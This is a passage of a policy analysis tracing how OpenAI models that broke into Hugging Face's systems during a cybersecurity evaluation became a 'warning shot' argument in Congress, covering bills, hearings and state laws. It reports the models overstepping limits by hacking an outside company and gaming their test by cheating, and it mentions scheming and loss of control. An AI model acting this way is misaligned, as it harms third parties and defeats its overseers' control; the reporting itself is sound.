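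Anthropic had said that nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier versions, so an official who accepted the argument in April would have relied mostly on evidence from laboratory behaviour and early prototypes. The finance ministries and cyber agencies did not take up the argument in their main statements that spring, but in July they had a real case to consider.

### From "security incident" to "warning shot"

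That case was the Hugging Face intrusion, in which OpenAI models under evaluation broke into the company's systems without anyone telling them to.

OpenAI at first described this mainly as a security problem. It used the term "security incident" in the title of its 21 July disclosure, which is cited in Redwood Research's *The OpenAI–HuggingFace incident*, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, used the same term. But Zvi reports in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation* that Micah Carroll, an OpenAI researcher, said publicly early on that the event should convince people that misalignment would be a key concern.

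By 26 August OpenAI had moved towards Carroll's view. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it called the models' actions misaligned and the event a "warning shot" showing that loss-of-control incidents were now possible. It blamed the models' attempts to cheat on their test and their reluctance to give up on tasks that seemed impossible. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company's training may have accidentally reinforced some of this behaviour.

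In September, OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it had first understood the event "primarily as a security issue". It now described hacking as one of several ways misalignment can cause trouble. A wider review had turned up other cases, and OpenAI was notifying dozens of outside parties, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026).

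How the incident is described affects the remedy. A company can fix a security problem with better barriers, but it has to train a misaligned model differently. OpenAI said it was doing both. It paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on the models it was preparing for release. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold in late August. This is probably the clearest case of a hacking incident slowing AI development, although OpenAI paused voluntarily and could resume at any time.

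### Misaligned models or careless people?

Many AI safety specialists thought the event confirmed what they had been saying for years. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, described it as a wake-up call about loss of control (Kahn and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*). Peter Wallich, who used to work at AISI, said in the same article that people had often dismissed misalignment as science fiction until recently.

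Others blamed the people who ran the tests. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit, told a House hearing in December that such incidents "trace back to human decisions". People had designed the test environment, set the objectives and supervised the runs, he said, and the law could require them to do so with reasonable care. Johnson reported that METR also thought AI companies had contributed to these incidents by deliberately lowering their safeguards during tests. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who has audited systems for nuclear plants, said that such plants often physically disconnect critical systems from the internet, which OpenAI had not done.

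OpenAI's own findings strongly support this view. The tests ran without the protections the company uses for customers. OpenAI later estimated that its monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face if it had been running. In a follow-up test, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 under the settings used in ChatGPT.

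Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, went further in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*. He said the system had not gone rogue, because it did what it was asked, by cheating. Hobbhahn replied that breaking into another company was plainly not an acceptable way to do the task. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, agreed with Woodward. A forum post, *The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face*, argued that this explanation became harder to defend after reports of similar behaviour in other OpenAI tests.

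Hobbhahn's argument is stronger. Careless testing explains why the models were able to break in but not why they tried, so they were misaligned however badly OpenAI had set up the test.

It is less clear whether OpenAI lost control. Booth reported that observers considered this the first real-world case of loss of control, but OpenAI was still able to start shutting the tests down once it noticed what was happening. The event is therefore more like the hospital example in which a software firm switches off an agent that has broken in to finish a job than the one in which copies of the agent keep coming back.

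A politician could accept Chilson's account and still worry about more capable models, because companies may keep taking shortcuts. The computer scientist Justin Cappos said in NYU Tandon's *What Went Wrong* that competition gives a company little incentive to impose safety controls if its rivals do not.

Hugging Face, the victim of the best-known hack by AI agents, wanted fewer restrictions on AI after the attack. Its staff had used a Chinese model to deal with the attack because the leading American models refused requests that looked too much like hacking. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Kahn and Forlini that defenders need open models they can use without asking anyone's permission. His argument was about defence, and acting on it would, if anything, loosen control over models.

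### The first bills

Some members of Congress connected the hack to loss of control within two days. By 23 July, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, had proposed an "AI Kill Switch Act". The act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in a "loss-of-control scenario", meaning one in which the model takes a risky action its developer did not intend (Reuters, *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'*, 2026). It would also require companies to keep the ability to shut their models down.

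In August, Lieu said that Congress needed to pass the bill that year because models were already breaking into other companies without authorisation, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). DW reported that he also spoke of preventing "catastrophic harm". His statements meet the third test, that an official cites a cyber event as a reason to worry about control.

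Other politicians used the same event to support different proposals. Six House members from both parties proposed independent security audits of the most powerful models. Mark Warner said the hack showed why AI companies should have to submit their models to the NSA before release, a requirement he had proposed before OpenAI disclosed the hack. According to the Senate Commerce Committee, Senator Maria Cantwell brought up the hack at a hearing the following week and then turned to AI's ability to design viruses and toxins.

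In August, fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records of the incident. They wrote that the company was unable or unwilling to ensure the safety of its products, according to *The Great Misalignment* (Gravestein, 2026). This was closer to a complaint about an unsafe product than to a warning about humanity's future, but it was an early sign of concern from officials outside Washington.

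### Hawley and Sanders

Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI in early September. He wrote to Altman that he would investigate the Hugging Face hack "along with growing allegations of the existential risk of new AI products" (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). He requested internal communications and technical information, and asked what would happen if AI agents hacked banks or utilities.

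Hawley was investigating the hack, but much of his letter's case for existential risk came from two AI company insiders. Jacob Coxon had just publicly quit Anthropic, writing that people who build AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, replied that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years above 10%. The Washington Examiner's *Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face* reported that a bipartisan backlash against frontier AI had reached a new high that week after Coxon's warning.

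Hawley was also worried about loss of control well before July. In September 2025 he and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI for the risk of "adverse AI incidents". According to Roll Call, these include loss of control, foreign adversaries using a system as a weapon, and serious damage to civil liberties or the labour market.

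Bernie Sanders held a panel in late April at which researchers named autonomous agents as the main danger to human control, according to an automated summary (Citizen Portal, *Researchers on Sanders panel*, 2026). In August he told OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause AI development or face action in the Senate (TechSpot, *Bernie Sanders tells OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta to pause AI development*, 2026). He then invited senators of both parties to a private briefing on 16 September about what he called AI's "extraordinary dangers" (Curi, *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm*, 2026).

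The choice of speakers suggests that the hack became part of an older argument. Hinton and Tegmark had been warning about AI for years. Cotra, whom Stan (2026) called a Hugging Face investigator in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, gave Sanders a speaker who had studied a real event.

On the same day, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, and organisations including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies wrote to the Senate's leaders. They said the summer's incidents and the whistleblowers' accounts made it clear that advanced AI posed "plausibly existential risks", and they asked for binding federal standards. Their claim about existential risk goes well beyond the evidence. The disclosed damage at Hugging Face was limited to some credentials and internal data. To conclude that AI could cause extinction, one must also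 argue that much more capable models would behave in the same way and that nobody could stop them. The hack makes the first claim more believable but provides little evidence about the second.

### A hearing that changed subject

The Senate hearing that Hawley chaired on 30 September, titled "Rogue AI", shows how the subject could shift from hacking to control. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) describes the Hugging Face incident as the main example. But Hobbhahn also discussed scheming, in which a model knowingly deceives people while pursuing other goals, and said that leading companies might have fully automated AI researchers within two years. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described companies putting AI systems in charge of building their successors.

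Only one of the five witnesses, Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security company Dragos, came from the cybersecurity business. He described a case of ordinary misuse, in which a person used AI to attack a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. The AI rapidly tried thousands of password combinations, but the attack failed because the utility had taken the ordinary precaution of changing its default passwords.

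Most Republicans on the subcommittee did not follow Hawley. Joni Ernst supported stronger safeguards but argued that China would not pause if America did. Gary Peters, a Democrat, also worried about falling behind. Ruben Gallego, another Democrat, doubted that China, which tightly controls the internet, would let AI agents operate unchecked. By this stage the senators were arguing about how fast to develop AI, a question that better cybersecurity could not settle.

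The White House had responded the day before, when AI executives met Trump and signed a commitment to certain safety values, including layers of controls and audits. Trump called it "morally binding", meaning that no law required the companies to keep it.

### What Congress had in front of it by December

The House returned to the subject in a hearing on 2 December. The House Oversight Committee's *Defend, Detect, Disclose* (2026) described the hearing's topic more narrowly, as "AI-enabled cyber incidents". Democrats promised investigations and new rules when the next Congress began in January. Maxwell Frost argued that companies able to build such models also had to secure their own systems.

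At that hearing, Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation asked Congress to require that AI models be tested for dangerous cyber capabilities before release. He also wanted independent evaluators to monitor the pace of AI development, a proposal that goes well beyond hacking. White reports in *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents* that some members still thought existing law might be enough, despite the difficulty of proving intent.

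The broadest new proposal was the SAFE AI Act. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Companies would have to publish safety frameworks and follow them, or face civil penalties. They would also have to disclose how they use AI to do research and development autonomously.

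| Proposal | Main provision | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Murphy's liability bill | Developers and operators answer in court for hacking by their agents | Hacking |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | NIST writes standards for securing AI agents | Security of agents |
| House audit bill | Developers submit powerful models to independent security audits | Security |
| Warner's proposal | Developers submit powerful models to the NSA before release | National security |
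| AI Kill Switch Act | Companies keep the ability to shut models down, and the government can order them to | Loss of control |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | The Department of Energy tests advanced AI | Loss of control, foreign misuse, civil liberties and jobs |
| SAFE AI Act outline | Companies follow published safety frameworks and disclose automated research | Frontier AI in general |

By early December, Congress had passed none of these. Three of the seven clearly go beyond security, and one of those three predates the hack.

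### Other reasons for alarm

Hacking was only one of the things worrying people about AI in the second half of 2026. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of creating their successors. The request would make sense even if no AI agent had ever hacked anything. The organisers had probably started before the disclosure, since a week is a short time to write a letter and collect 1,100 signatures, though news of the hack may have helped them find signatories.

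Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and in November he outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. He opposed a general pause but proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

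Cyber risk is more prominent in Amodei's warnings than in these remedies. His prediction that a swarm of agents might take over the internet, a claim Ciaran Martin attacked in September, is about hacking, but the waiting period would mainly slow AI self-improvement. A senator persuaded by Amodei might therefore have started with hacking and ended up worried about self-improvement, or might never have focused on hacking at all.

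The midterm elections gave politicians another reason to be tough on AI companies. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) reports that voters passed 46 of 47 measures restricting data centre development, and that Gallup found 70% of Americans opposed having an AI data centre in their area. People can oppose a data centre near their home without having any view about rogue agents. The House Democrats' tone in December may have owed as much to these results as to Hugging Face.

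Polls do not show how much the hack changed public opinion about AI catastrophe. Giella cites a Politico poll in which about two in three Americans saw at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in May 2023, 61% had already said that AI could threaten civilisation. The questions differ too much to measure a change, and no known pair of polls asked the same question shortly before and after July. But most Americans seem to have been ready to agree with such statements long before any hack by an AI agent.

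### An entry point for whom?

Cyber risk did much better on the third test after July than it had in the spring. Lieu and Moran wrote a bill about loss of control, citing hacking as the reason, and Hawley's hearing covered both subjects in one afternoon. But the politicians who reacted most strongly were mostly worried already, so the hack was not their entry point. Hawley had his 2025 bill, Sanders had his April panel, and Lieu had co-sponsored a bill in 2023 to stop AI from launching nuclear weapons. The hack made their concern more urgent and gave them a better example.

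Some officials may have become concerned about loss of control without anyone recording it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor, told Kahn and Forlini that American regulators had now had several wake-up moments, including Mythos and Hugging Face. Connor Leahy, who campaigns against the development of superintelligence, said people he knew in Washington were "already freaking out". Both men are sympathetic to the concern, and neither named an official who had come to share it.

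The Trump administration and the committees responsible for security mostly kept treating AI hacking as a cyber problem. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Not If, But When* announced a hearing for 10 December on frontier AI, encryption and readiness for a major incident. Three of the four witnesses came from companies or coalitions that work on cybersecurity.

The hack had also not led to any new binding federal duties for AI developers by early December. The main binding rules were state laws in California, New York and Illinois, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares. California and New York adopted theirs in 2025, so the hack cannot have caused them.

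Those two laws would not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face hack. Booth found that companies must disclose a critical safety incident only if it risks harm on the scale that SB 53 defines as catastrophic. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's law, said that the version the legislature first passed would have covered it, but that the governor signed a weaker one after lobbying by OpenAI and others.
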